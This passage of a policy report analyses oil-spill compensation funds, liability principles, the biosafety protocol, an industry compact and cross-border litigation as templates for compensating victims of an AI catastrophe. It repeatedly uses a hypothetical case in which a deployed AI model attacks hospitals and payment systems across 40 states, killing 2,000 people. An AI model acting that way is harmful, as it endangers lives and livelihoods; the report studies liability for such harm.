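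| Supplementary Fund | The same kind of companies, in states that have opted in | 750 million SDR, about $1 billion | 34 |

The treaty texts in the IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) cap a shipowner's liability at 4.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 5,000 tons, plus 631 SDR for each additional ton, up to a maximum. Owners lose the cap only if they meant to cause the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that it would probably result. They owe nothing if the damage resulted from war, an exceptional natural disaster, sabotage by a third party, or a government's failure to maintain lights and other navigational aids.

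Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Member states must check the insurance of every such tanker that uses their ports, including tankers registered in countries outside the treaty. Members of an AI convention could likewise refuse to let a foreign developer sell in their countries without proof of insurance, even if the developer's home state had not joined.

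The 1992 Fund pays when losses exceed the owner's cap, when the owner cannot pay, and in some cases when the owner has a defence. It therefore covers sabotage but not war. Claimants must prove that the oil came from a ship, but they don't have to identify its owner. In February 2024 the barge Gulfstream capsized off Tobago, and its oil also reached the Dutch island of Bonaire. The barge had no insurer and its flag was unknown. The tug involved escaped from arrest in Angola. At the end of 2025 investigators still had not established who owned the barge, but the Fund had paid almost 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (about US$6.5 million). Hugging Face would have been in a much better position with a fund like this, because it could not tell whose model had attacked it.

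Members can raise the caps without a new round of ratifications. A committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, can adopt an increase by a two-thirds majority, according to IMO's *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation*. The increase then fails only if at least a quarter of members object within a set period. Members used this procedure in 2000 to raise the caps by about half. The new amounts took effect in November 2003 and have not changed since.

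### How much each company contributes

The Fund does not build up a large reserve for future disasters. Each year its members estimate what it will need and divide the bill by tonnage:

**company's contribution = total levy × (oil the company received ÷ oil received in all member states)**

In November 2025 the Fund's members set a levy of £8 million for administration and smaller claims. Companies in member states had received 1,425 million tonnes of oil in 2024, so they owed about 0.56 pence a tonne, or about £56,000 for a refinery that had received 10 million tonnes. For a large spill, the Fund charges only companies in states that were members when the spill happened, and it uses the tonnage from the year before, so a company can't avoid the bill by cutting its imports afterwards.

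Companies in India received 17% of the 2024 oil, and companies in Japan and South Korea received about 10% each. Thirty-eight member states received none, so nobody there pays into the 1992 Fund, but the fund gives their coasts the same protection.

Governments have to tell the Fund how much oil each company received. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had reports outstanding, and the Dominican Republic owed 26 years of them. If a state is two or more years behind, the Fund delays payment of the government's own claims but still pays the country's fishers and hoteliers. The Supplementary Fund is stricter and pays nobody in a state until the government has filed every report due. Since 2023, the Fund has been able to bill companies based on estimates. These measures seem to work well enough, since companies have paid 98% of their contributions.

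### From a claim to a payment

In June 2024 a dredger hit the tanker Marine Honour in Singapore, and oil spread to the Malaysian coast. Malay Mail (2025) reported that 137 fishers in Johor Bahru had claimed 609,762 ringgit, an average of about $1,000 each. The tanker's insurer owed at most S$8 million, and the Fund could cover further claims up to about S$355 million. The Fund plans to recover some of its money from the dredger's side, which has set aside S$32 million.

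Under the general criteria of the IOPC Funds (2020), the fishers must show that contamination caused them a loss that can be measured in money, and how much they lost. The IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Claims Manual* (2019) lists claims that may qualify, including those for clean-up, property damage, lost income in fishing and tourism, and some environmental costs. For environmental harm, the treaty covers only lost profits and the cost of reasonable work to restore what the oil damaged.

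A fisher whose boat stays clean may still lose a season's income if the authorities close the fishing grounds. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damage to the claimant's own property. The Fund accepts claims for such loss if it is closely enough linked to the contamination. Its assessors look at how near the business was to the oil, how much it depended on the affected waters, whether it had other sources of supply or income, and how much it was part of the local economy.

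Businesses further down the chain usually fail this test. After the Sea Empress spilled oil off Wales in 1996, Tilbury, a Devon seafood processor, claimed for the shellfish it could no longer buy. An English court held that companies with such indirect losses could not claim from the Fund, according to the environmental news site edie. In the test case, a shop that could not take payments resembles the fisher with a clean boat, and the shop's wholesaler resembles Tilbury. The Fund's rule is still more generous than the space treaty, which might exclude both. An AI treaty would need to specify where along the chain compensation stops.

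If the accepted claims exceed the cap, all claimants receive the same percentage of their claims. Assessors rarely know the total early on, so the Fund often pays a low percentage at first and raises it later. A government can increase its citizens' share by agreeing to collect its own claim last.

Victims must sue within three years of the damage and no later than six years after the incident. Submitting a claim form does not meet these deadlines, but a victim who is already suing the shipowner can formally notify the Fund of that case instead of suing it separately. Courts in the countries where the oil caused damage hear the claims, and other member countries must enforce their judgments. Under the nuclear rule, by contrast, foreign victims must sue in the country of the accident. The oil rule would suit the 40 injured states in the test case because their citizens could sue at home. In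 the variant where State A owns the developer, immunity would not protect State A, because states give up that defence for ships they use commercially.

Most claims never reach a judge. After the Princess Empress sank in the Philippines in February 2023, the Fund and the insurer opened a joint claims office, which registered 40,842 claims, mostly from fishing communities. By the end of 2025, the Fund and the insurer had paid 36,873 of them.

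### Erika, Prestige and Hebei Spirit

The system has worked less well after the largest spills. The Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999, when compensation was capped at 135 million SDR, or about €185 million. Victims claimed about €389 million and received about €130 million. At first the Fund paid only half of each accepted claim. It was able to pay claims in full from 2003 because the French government and Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship, agreed to collect their own claims last.

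French courts also convicted Total and the Italian society that had certified the Erika as seaworthy, and ordered them and others to pay about €200 million in damages. The last appeal ended in 2012, almost 13 years after the spill. The treaty bars claims against charterers and anyone who performs services for the ship unless they were reckless, and the courts found that these defendants had been.

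The Prestige sank off Spain in November 2002 and polluted the Spanish, French and Portuguese coasts. Spain's Supreme Court put the losses at €1,439 million, according to the IOPC Funds (2022). Of this, €554 million was for environmental and moral damage, which the Fund does not cover. The shipowner's insurer and the Fund had €171.5 million between them for the other losses, and claimants in the Spanish case were due 15.22% of their losses. The Spanish court ordered the final distribution in 2019, 17 years after the spill.

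The Spanish court also refused to let the Prestige's owner rely on its liability cap, and held the owner's insurer liable for up to $1 billion. Victims have found it much harder to win damages from the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the ship. Spain sued the bureau in New York and lost in 2012. The Fund is suing it in France, where the bureau has claimed sovereign immunity. That case was still open in 2025, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*. AI companies also pay outsiders to test their models, so a treaty should state whether victims can sue a tester that approved a dangerous model.

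In December 2007 a drifting crane barge struck the tanker Hebei Spirit off South Korea, spilling oil. The tanker's owner was liable even though the ship was at anchor. The IOPC Funds (2020) reported that people filed 127,483 claims for 4,227 billion won. The courts rejected more than half of the claims and awarded 432.9 billion won, about a tenth of the sum claimed. The owner's insurer and the Fund paid 321.6 billion won, 74% of the award. Claimants received more than that because a special law allowed the Korean government to pay them in full and recover what it could from the insurer and the Fund. The last court proceedings ended in November 2019.

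The Supplementary Fund would have covered the whole award, but Korea had not joined it when the spill happened, as Interspill's *Current IOPC Fund Issues* notes. At the exchange rate applied to the Prestige, 750 million SDR would have been about €950 million, enough for everything in that judgment except the environmental and moral damage. No spill has yet required payment from the Supplementary Fund, so nobody knows how well it would work.

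### Why the United States stayed out

The United States helped negotiate the oil conventions but never ratified them. Many senators thought the caps were too low and did not want a treaty to override state laws, some of which imposed unlimited liability. In 1984 governments agreed to higher caps, partly to persuade the United States to join. Then in March 1989 the Exxon Valdez spilled about 37,000 tonnes of crude oil in Alaska, and Congress instead passed its own law, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

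The Act makes the ship's owner and operator strictly liable up to a cap. They lose the cap if they were grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule, either of which is much easier to prove than the recklessness the treaty requires. U.S. states can still impose more liability. A tax on each barrel of oil pays for a national fund, which could originally spend up to $1 billion on one spill. The Act also lets people claim profits they lost because of damage to property or natural resources they did not own.

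The US Oil Pollution Act covers drilling rigs as well as ships. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster cost BP about $65 billion, including clean-up and fines. That is roughly 60 times what the International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds, which the oil industry finances to compensate victims of tanker spills, have paid in their history. A rich defendant with no effective cap on its liability can pay far more than an industry fund, provided the disaster does not bankrupt it.

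The United States might refuse to ratify an AI convention for similar reasons. If the treaty replaced state laws such as California's rule against blaming the AI with a low cap on liability, American victims could be worse off, and their senators would have a good reason to vote against it.

### What an AI fund could tax

Under a scheme like the one for oil spills, the AI developer would be liable first, up to a cap, and would carry insurance. An industry fund would pay the rest. The fund would also pay when a thief had released the model or nobody could trace the developer. The scheme's drafters would have to decide what to tax to finance the fund.

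| Levy on | Who would report it | What it would miss | How companies could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Developers, checked against data-centre records | Danger that customers add later by modifying a model | Train in a non-member state, or report one training run as several |
| Revenue from AI | Developers, checked by auditors and tax authorities | Free models, and models a developer uses only internally | Book AI sales as advertising or office software |
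| AI chips | A few chip designers and manufacturers | How buyers use the chips | Smuggle chips, or buy them from a manufacturer in a non-member state |

Of the three, training compute probably tracks danger most closely, but it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. Advanced chips are the easiest to count because so few companies make them. But a chip levy would also charge hospitals and weather forecasters, and it would depend on the few countries where those companies are based.

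Revenue is the most practical basis for contributions to a fund that might have to start without the United States or China. The oil funds collect from companies in the countries that import oil, so they don't need the countries that export it to join. An AI fund could charge developers on their sales in member states, wherever they trained their models. A compute threshold could still determine which developers had to pay. Developers of published models that earn nothing would owe nothing on sales, so they might have to pay a fee based on training compute instead.

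Reporting would be harder to enforce for AI than it is for oil. The Fund can pressure a government that fails to report by delaying its claims, because that government may want compensation for a spill on its own coast. But State A might have no victims, and then it would have no claims to delay. Members would instead have to pressure the developer, by barring it from their markets until it reported and paid.

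Under an AI fund, honest companies would also pay for dishonest ones. Oil importers already face this problem with the "dark fleet", old tankers with doubtful insurance that often carry oil under sanctions. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* records governments' concern in November 2025 about what these ships could cost the Funds. The Funds also charge a refinery the same per tonne whether it hires well-kept tankers or rusty ones. An AI fund could charge less to developers that pass independent safety tests, but it would need tests that predict accidents.

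### What a 1% levy would raise

Frontier developers together now earn well over $100 billion a year. Nobody can give an exact figure, partly because some of the largest do not report their AI revenue separately. If the total is $150 billion, a 1% levy would raise $1.5 billion a year.

At that rate the fund would need 200 years to collect the $300 billion lost in the test case. If it invested the money at 5%, it would need about 49 years. If revenue grew by 30% every year and the fund earned no interest, it would reach the target in the sixteenth year, but by then the developers would have to earn nearly $8 trillion a year.

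The fund could instead borrow after a catastrophe and repay the loan from later levies. Repaying $300 billion over 20 years at 5% interest would cost about $24 billion a year, or 16% of the developers' current revenue. The developer that caused the catastrophe might be bankrupt, and if it had been one of five equal contributors, the other four would each owe 25% more. Lenders would probably want a government guarantee, so taxpayers would again carry much of the risk.

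Even 1% is high compared with what the oil industry pays. The levies set in November 2025 came to £34.5 million, or about 2.4 pence per tonne of oil received in 2024. At $70 a barrel, a tonne of crude is worth about $500, so the levy is less than 0.01% of the oil's value.

If the fund paid bereaved families first, one year's income from a 1% levy would still provide $750,000 for each of the 2,000 families. The oil treaties give them no priority. If the Supplementary Fund's limit of about $1 billion applied and courts accepted the full $300 billion in losses, every claimant would receive about a third of 1% of their losses. A family with an accepted claim of $1 million would get roughly $3,300, and a bank that had lost $1 billion would get $3.3 million.

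## Leaving compensation to national law: hazardous activities and modified organisms

The space, nuclear and oil treaties specify who must pay, for what kinds of damage, and by what procedure. Governments can also agree on a goal and let each country write most of the rules. They did this for hazardous activities in general, in non-binding principles finished in 2006, and for genetically modified organisms, in a binding 2010 protocol. Countries with very different legal systems could join an AI agreement of this kind without changing much of their law. That would make it easier to negotiate than a full liability convention, but it would also guarantee victims much less.

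### From liability for lawful acts to two separate texts

In 1978 the International Law Commission began studying what a state owes when a lawful activity on its territory harms another state even though everyone took care, a question its work on state responsibility had left out. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) is a history of the project by the person who led it from 1997 to 2006.

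The first special rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, preferred flexible negotiation between the states concerned. States would have to inform and consult each other about dangers, but failing to do so would not by itself give anyone a right to claim. Julio Barboza, who succeeded him in 1985, at first wanted to make the state strictly liable, but critics objected that the activities were lawful. By 1996 he had moved strict liability to the operator and proposed that the state pay only if it had failed to take due care.

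Developing countries had a different worry, that hosting a hazardous business would make them liable for dangers that a foreign company managed and that they had no means of assessing. In 1984 gas from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the American company Union Carbide controlled the plant. Barboza suggested holding a state accountable only if it knew of the danger or could have known. He later suggested presuming that it knew unless the evidence showed otherwise, but this did not reassure developing countries. State B in the test case could make the same complaint, because it hosts the servers but may know nothing about the model.

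In 1997 the Commission split the topic and gave priority to prevention. Most governments wanted it to finish the work on liability as well, but some, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic, preferred to abandon that work. The Commission adopted articles on prevention in 2001 and principles on allocating loss in 2006. By then, 28 years after work on the topic began, little remained of the idea that a state itself must pay for harm from lawful activities.

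### What the 2006 principles recommend

The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) deal with harm that occurs even though the state where the activity took place (the "state of origin") met its duty to prevent it. Their main aim is "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims, who can be people, companies or states.

The state of origin should make the operator, or another suitable person, liable without proof of fault. It should require the operator to hold insurance or other financial security and, where appropriate, require an industry-wide fund. If these measures are not enough, the state should ensure that more money is available. National law can cap liability and allow defences if these are consistent with the aim of prompt and adequate compensation. The Commission chose not to fix the share of the loss that the state or anyone else should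 bear.

In the test case, the recommendation about extra money would matter most, since no insurer or industry fund is likely to have $300 billion. It is also the vaguest, so a government could set aside a modest sum and argue that it had followed the principles.

The same gap exists in deep-sea mining. As Pemmaraju notes, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised in 2011 that a state sponsoring a mining company is not liable for damage the company causes if the state took all necessary and appropriate measures. Victims could then go unpaid if the company had no money, so the judges suggested a trust fund.

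The principles define the operator as the person in command or control of the activity when the incident happens. In the test case this is probably the developer, which was running the model, although it could argue that the customer was directing the model. If a stranger retrains a published model and uses it for an attack, the stranger is the operator. This rule is fairer to developers than the space treaty's permanent liability, but it may leave victims with a defendant who has no money.

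After an accident, the state of origin must promptly notify the countries at risk and ensure that someone takes response measures, which are steps to contain and repair the damage. The affected countries must also do what they can to limit their losses. Foreign victims should have access to the same standard of remedies in the state of origin as local victims, and to the information they need for a claim. For AI, that information could include the developer's logs and test results.

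### The limit to physical consequences

Like the 2001 prevention articles, the principles apply only to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". According to the Commission's commentary on those articles, the activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. In the commentary's example, an accidental explosion at a weapons depot would be covered, but a later war fought with the weapons would not.

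By that reasoning, the principles would cover a data centre fire that spread smoke across a border, but might not cover a cyberattack launched from the same building. The injured states could answer that a model changes the physical state of the machines it attacks, and that a ventilator stopping is a physical event. The payment failure would again be harder for them to argue, especially because the commentary on the principles links ordinary economic loss to a death, an injury or damaged property.

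The text also suits AI better in that it does not list hazardous activities. The Commission left out a list partly because new technology would soon make it out of date. Pemmaraju thinks governments could apply parts of the prevention standard to cyberattacks, and cites work by Akiko Takano that compares cyberattacks with pollution. That would help establish what care a state must take, but it would not help a court decide who should pay for harm that occurred even though everyone took care.

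### The General Assembly's response

The Commission recommended that the UN General Assembly endorse the principles and urge states to carry them out. The UN General Assembly (2006) instead took note of them and commended them to governments' attention. It returned to the subject in 2007, 2010, 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 without turning either text into a treaty. In the 2019 debate, some delegations favoured a single convention combining the two, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 74th session*.

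The latest resolution follows a draft by the UN General Assembly's Sixth Committee, *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022). In it, the Assembly commends the principles "once again", invites governments to comment on what form they should take, and puts the subject on the agenda of the session that opens in September 2027, when the principles will be 21 years old.

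An injured state could cite the principles in negotiations, but it could not base a compensation claim on them. The Commission did not try to establish which of them, if any, reflect customary law. They may be more useful to a government that wants to propose an AI convention. One principle says that states should make every effort to conclude agreements on particular hazardous activities where such agreements would be effective, with industry or state funds to supplement what the operator can pay. The Sixth Committee adopted its 2022 draft without a vote, so no government has recently objected to that idea strongly enough to force a vote.

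### Why the biosafety negotiators settled for less

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 treaty, regulates trade in living modified organisms, which are plants, animals and microbes with new combinations of genes created by modern biotechnology. The term covers seeds but not flour, which is no longer alive. The negotiators could not agree on liability, so they promised to start work on it and try to finish within four years. They finished in October 2010.

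Many developing countries wanted a civil liability convention with strict liability, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Countries that exported modified crops resisted, as did the industry, which said its products had never damaged biological diversity. Exporters also feared that importing countries would use insurance requirements to block trade. The American Society of International Law describes the result as an attempt to reconcile the industry's economic priorities with governments' wish to hold it accountable.

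Governments reached the compromise at a meeting in Bonn in 2008. They would accept binding rules under which a public authority orders the operator to repair damage, along with a single binding article on civil liability and non-binding guidelines for the rest. The European Union already had a similar system for environmental damage under a 2004 directive. An authority can order repairs without waiting for a victim to sue, and governments did not have to agree on how their courts should handle private claims. It probably also helped that several recent civil liability treaties had attracted very few members. The negotiators ultimately did not adopt any guidelines.

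### How the duty to respond works

Under the United Nations' *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (2010), damage means a measurable and significant harm to biological diversity, taking risks to human health into account. When it occurs, each member's law must provide for the following steps:

1. The operator immediately informs the competent authority, assesses the damage and takes appropriate response measures.
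2. The authority identifies the operator that caused the damage, makes its own assessment and decides what the operator must do.
3. If the operator fails to act, the authority may do the work itself.
4. The authority can recover its costs from the operator.

The operator must also act before damage occurs if available information shows that damage is sufficiently likely without a timely response. Once there is damage, the first aim is to restore what was there before, or its nearest equivalent. If that is impossible, the operator may have to replace what was lost with something else, elsewhere if necessary. The authority must give reasons for its orders, and the operator can ask for a review, but the authority can normally still act during the review.

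National law settles most of the remaining questions. Each country decides who counts as the operator, choosing from a list that includes the developer, permit holder, importer and carrier. It also decides how to prove causation, which defences to allow, and whether to have time limits, caps or compulsory insurance. For injuries and property damage connected with the harm to biodiversity, a member must aim to have adequate rules, but it can rely on its existing law, whether strict or based on fault. A country whose courts give victims very little could therefore join without offering them much more.

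The protocol has no rules on which country's courts should hear a claim, and members do not have to enforce each other's orders. It requires members to apply their rules to organisms that come from countries outside the protocol. It also covers accidental and illegal movements across borders, so an exporter cannot avoid liability just because the seed was shipped by accident.

### Members and use

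The supplementary protocol took effect on 5 March 2018, more than seven years after governments adopted it. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol* lists 55 members of the supplementary protocol, including the European Union, Germany, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. The Cartagena Protocol has 173 members. The United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada, which together grow most of the world's modified crops, are not members of the supplementary protocol, nor are China and Australia. Brazil signed it in 2012 but has not ratified it.

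No government appears to have publicly reported using the protocol to make an operator repair damage. As the protocol required, its members had a study done on financial security. The study, prepared for the Convention on Biological Diversity, found relatively little research that dealt directly with insuring damage to biodiversity.

### The companies' Compact

While governments were negotiating the protocol, six biotechnology companies (BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta) offered a contract called the Compact as an alternative. *A Compact (Contractual Compensation Mechanism)*, a paper from their trade association, CropLife International, says they began largely because people kept asking, "If your products are so safe, why don't you stand behind them?" The companies signed in June 2010, four months before governments adopted the protocol.

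Under CropLife International's *The Compact* (2010), only states can bring claims. A state that believes a company's organism has damaged its biodiversity can take the company to binding arbitration administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The companies accept this in advance, while states can choose whether to use the Compact. The state does not have to prove carelessness, but it must show that the damage would not have happened without the organism and that it resulted directly from the genetic change. The claim fails if an unmodified crop of the same species would have done the same damage.

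A company that loses in arbitration must repair the damage, or pay compensation if repair is not feasible or would cost more than the damage is worth. The cap for one incident is 30 million SDR (a little over $40 million) for repair alone and 15 million SDR for compensation alone. States that claim for the same incident share that amount. The arbitrators must also consider any benefits from releasing the organism.

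Each company pays only for its own share of the damage, and there is no common fund. Its share shrinks if somebody else altered the organism without permission or ignored the safety instructions, or if the claiming state had reviewed and accepted the risk of that damage when it authorised the organism. A state must claim within three years of when it knew or should have known of the damage, and within 20 years of the organism's first authorisation or release in that state.

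The research group EcoNexus complains in *Biotech Companies COMPACTing their responsibilties* that the Compact leaves out harm to property, health and life. Victims can still sue for these under national law. The omission is large, because the best-known losses from modified crops have been commercial. In 2006 traces of an unapproved Bayer rice turned up in the American supply, and foreign buyers stopped buying. Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay American farmers up to $750 million, about 18 times the Compact's higher cap. The Compact would not have covered any of it.

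No state is publicly known to have brought a claim under the Compact. Mergers have since turned the six companies into four.

### Modified organisms and AI models

Modified organisms are in some ways a better comparison for AI than satellites or tankers, because they can multiply and change after their maker releases them.

| | Living modified organism | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| How it spreads | Through seeds, pollen and animals, often over several seasons | Through copied files, within minutes; it can also act abroad without moving |
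| How it changes after release | Crossbreeding, mutation or deliberate breeding | Retraining, new instructions or added software tools |
| How to trace it | A laboratory test, if the inserted genes are known | Logs, if someone kept them; an altered copy may be hard to link to its source |
| How to stop it | Destroy the crop, though wild relatives may keep the genes | Shut down a hosted model; published copies stay out of reach |
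| Where a government can check it first | At the border, through an import permit | Often nowhere, if people can use a foreign service online |

An importing country can demand a risk assessment and a local contact before it permits any seed to enter, so its authority already knows whom to order to respond. Most of the 40 injured states in the test case would never have approved the model or dealt with its developer. The biosafety protocol also applies only if an organism has crossed a border, but the model stays on servers in State B while its effects cross the border. An AI protocol would therefore have to cover remote actions explicitly.

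Authorities would find damage from AI easier to measure than damage from modified organisms. Hospital staff know when their systems stopped working, but biologists may disagree for years about how many butterflies a meadow had before a modified crop arrived.

### A duty to respond in the test case

Suppose all the states involved had joined a protocol that imposed the duty to respond on AI developers. As soon as hospitals began to fail, the developer would have to report what it knew, find out what the model was doing and stop it. Authorities could also order the developer to give the hospitals technical help. The developer could not delay by disputing whether it had been careless.

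If the $300 billion in losses built up evenly over a week, each hour would add about $1.8 billion, roughly the total that the Brussels nuclear convention provides for one accident. Shutting the model down a day earlier would prevent about $43 billion in losses, more than any of the compensation funds in the nuclear and oil treaties could pay.

But the authority must first identify the operator, and after the July 2026 intrusion Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs whose model was responsible. An AI protocol could require every frontier developer to search its records when a member state reports a serious attack of unknown origin, and to answer within a day. The biosafety protocol has no such rule. It places the duty to inform on the operator, and a developer that has not noticed what its model is doing will not report it.

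Forty authorities could also give conflicting orders. One might demand that the model be shut down immediately, while another wanted it monitored but kept running because hospitals in its country depended on it. If the operator were the developer under State A's law, the server company under State B's and the customer under State C's, each could wait for the others to act. A workable protocol would name one authority to lead the response, most likely in the state that can physically turn off the servers.

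Governments could then recover their emergency spending, such as the cost of rebuilding hospital networks, if they managed to make a company abroad pay. The duty to respond would not compensate the bereaved families, who would have to sue under national law and might have to prove fault.

### A developers' compact in the test case

Frontier developers could sign a contract like the Compact without waiting for a treaty. An injured state could then take the developer to arbitration even if State A refused to appear before an international court. Courts in most countries also enforce foreign arbitral awards under a 1958 convention. For a government facing a developer in the United States or China, this could be the quickest route to a binding decision.

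The biotechnology companies' terms would be almost useless, though. 15 million SDR divided among 40 states is 375,000 SDR each, or about half a million dollars, against average losses of $7.5 billion. Nobody would receive anything for the 2,000 deaths. AI developers could agree to much higher limits, but would have little reason to unless they expected lawmakers to impose something worse. The biotechnology companies made their offer while more than a hundred governments were discussing a liability treaty.

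The defences would need changing too. If the customer in State C had removed the model's safeguards against the developer's instructions, the arbitrators could assign most of the damage to the customer, which had not signed and would not have to pay. The defence for accepted risks could also discourage governments from reviewing models, because a state that had reviewed the developer's safety tests and approved the model might recover less than one that had not reviewed them.

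A compact would bind only the developers that signed, and the most careless ones would probably stay out. Governments and hospitals could press them to join by buying only from members. Developers may still be more willing to promise a fast response than large payments. Searching logs, identifying their own models and shutting them down on an arbitrator's order would cost them little in an ordinary year, and in the test case saving a few hours would be worth more than any payment cap they are likely to accept.

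## Suing abroad: jurisdiction, immunity and enforcement

Without a treaty or a compact, the families of people who died would have to use the ordinary courts. Suppose a man in State D, one of the 40 injured states, died when the model disabled his hospital. His widow could sue the developer in State D, where the witnesses to the death are, or in State A, where the developer keeps its records and most of its money. In either state, the developer can try several times to block the case before the court considers whether the developer was careless.

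### Finding a court that will hear the case

Anyone can sue a company in its home courts, whatever the claim is about. Elsewhere, a court needs some link between the company and the country, and legal systems differ on how strong that link must be. English courts can hear a claim against a foreign company because the claimant suffered damage in England, provided England is also the proper place for the trial. American courts require more. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must itself have formed a connection with the state, and that injuring someone who lives there is not enough by itself.

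The developer sold its model to a customer in State C and may never have done business in State D. State D's courts can probably hear the widow's case if they follow the English approach, but they might have to dismiss it if they follow the American one. The nuclear treaties avoid this argument by giving jurisdiction to a single court.

If she sues in State A, jurisdiction is simple, but the developer may ask the judge to decline the case because a court in another country is better placed to hear it. The doctrine that allows this, *forum non conveniens*, is found mainly in common-law countries. American judges ask whether an adequate alternative court exists and then weigh practical matters such as where the evidence is. They give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of court than to an American's, and it normally doesn't matter that the claimant would recover less in the other court.

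The best-known dismissal followed the Bhopal gas leak of 1984. Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. India's parliament gave its government the exclusive right to represent the victims, and the government sued Union Carbide in New York, arguing that Indian courts could not handle the case. Union Carbide argued that they could. In May 1986 Judge John Keenan agreed with the company and dismissed the case, since the plant, most of the witnesses and nearly all the victims were in India. He required Union Carbide to accept Indian jurisdiction, give up any defence based on time limits, and pay whatever an Indian court awarded after a fair trial, but an appeals court removed the last condition.

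India then claimed more than $3 billion in its own courts. The case settled in February 1989 for $470 million, which India's Supreme Court approved without a trial. Officials eventually divided the money among more than 570,000 people, about $800 each before interest. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused the government's request for more.

An AI developer would have a weaker argument than Union Carbide had. No single foreign court is the obvious alternative when the victims live in 40 countries, and the most important evidence, such as test results and internal warnings, would be in State A. Judges outside the United States may also be more willing to keep such a case. Courts in the European Union generally cannot use *forum non conveniens* to dismiss a claim against a company based there. English courts can, but they eventually agreed to hear a case brought by more than 600,000 Brazilian claimants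 against the mining company BHP over a 2015 dam collapse. The High Court found BHP liable in November 2025.

### Whose law decides the claim

A court that accepts the case may apply another country's law. Under European Union rules, courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. A judge in State A following those rules would apply State D's law to the widow's claim and the laws of up to 39 other countries to the remaining claims. American states use various tests, many of which weigh each place's connections to the dispute.

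The choice of law can decide the outcome. Suppose a Californian developer argues that its AI acted on its own. California's AB 316 rules out that defence, but the claimant can rely on the statute only if the court applies Californian law. The chosen law usually also determines which losses the claimant can recover.

Courts follow their own procedure even when foreign law governs the claim. An American court applying State D's law would still let the widow's lawyers demand the developer's internal documents before trial. That may help her more than a generous liability rule, since she has no other way to find out what the developer knew.

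### Enforcing the judgment where the assets are

If the widow wins at home and the developer has no property there, she must ask a court in another country to enforce the judgment. Residents of the Ecuadorian Amazon have tried to do this for more than a decade. They sued the oil company Texaco in New York in 1993 over pollution. Texaco argued that the case belonged in Ecuador, and American courts agreed in 2002, after Chevron had bought the company. In 2011 an Ecuadorian court ordered Chevron to pay about $18 billion, which Ecuador's highest court later cut to $9.5 billion.

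Chevron had no significant assets in Ecuador. In 2014 a federal judge in New York found that the claimants' lawyers had obtained the judgment through fraud, including by promising the Ecuadorian judge a bribe, and barred them from enforcing it in the United States. Courts in Argentina, Brazil and Canada also rejected the claimants' attempts to enforce the judgment. An arbitration tribunal has since ordered Ecuador to pay Chevron about $220 million.

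Because of the fraud, the case is weak evidence of how courts treat judgments obtained honestly, and American courts do enforce many foreign judgments. But the Canadian claim failed for another reason. Chevron's Canadian subsidiary was a separate company, so its property could not be used to pay its parent's debt. An AI developer that holds its data centres and foreign cash in subsidiaries could use the same argument.

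The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is meant to make enforcement more predictable. With a few exceptions, its members must enforce each other's civil judgments if the case had one of the listed connections with the country where the claimant won. It took effect in September 2023, and its members include the European Union (without Denmark), the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Uruguay. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. The convention therefore does not apply in the two countries where most frontier developers keep their assets.

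Even if both countries belong to the convention, the widow's judgment might not qualify. One ground for enforcement covers judgments for death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, but only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. The widow would argue that the model acted in State D, where it disabled the hospital's computers, while the developer would argue that it acted in State B, where it was running. Businesses that lost only sales could not use this ground, but they could rely on another listed connection, such as the developer being based in the country where they sued.

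### When the defendant is a state

In the variant, State A owns the developer, so the widow must also deal with sovereign immunity. Courts once refused to hear almost any claim against a foreign state, but most countries now grant immunity only for governmental acts, not commercial ones. China kept absolute immunity until 1 January 2024, when a new law let its courts hear claims over a foreign state's business dealings and over some injuries and property damage in China.

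In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (FSIA) gives foreign states immunity unless an exception applies. The commercial exception depends on what the state did, not why, so buying boots for an army counts as commercial activity. A separate exception covers wrongs that cause death, injury or property damage in the United States. Congress wrote it mainly with traffic accidents in mind, and it does not cover policy decisions that the law leaves to a government's discretion.

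American courts have interpreted the second exception narrowly in hacking cases. In *John Doe v. The Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), an American citizen in Maryland had opened an infected email attachment. Spyware then allegedly recorded what his family did on the computer and communicated with a server in Ethiopia. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the "entire tort" must occur in the United States, including the act that leads to the injury. Ethiopia kept its immunity because its agents had formed their intent abroad and others had written the spyware abroad. The judges distinguished an earlier case in which Chilean agents had built and exploded a car bomb in Washington. Hayward (2017), in *Misinterpreting the 'Entire Tort' Requirement of the FSIA's Noncommercial Tort Exception*, calls the ruling an unexplained departure from precedent.

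A New York judge reached the same result in *Democratic Nat'l Comm. v. Russian Fed'n* (2019), the Democratic Party's lawsuit over the 2016 theft of its emails. Russian military intelligence had allegedly hacked at least 33 of the party's computers and moved the data through a machine it leased in Illinois. The judge called Russia the "primary wrongdoer" but dismissed the claim against it. He held that hacking was not commerce and that the remedy for hostile acts by foreign governments was state action such as sanctions.

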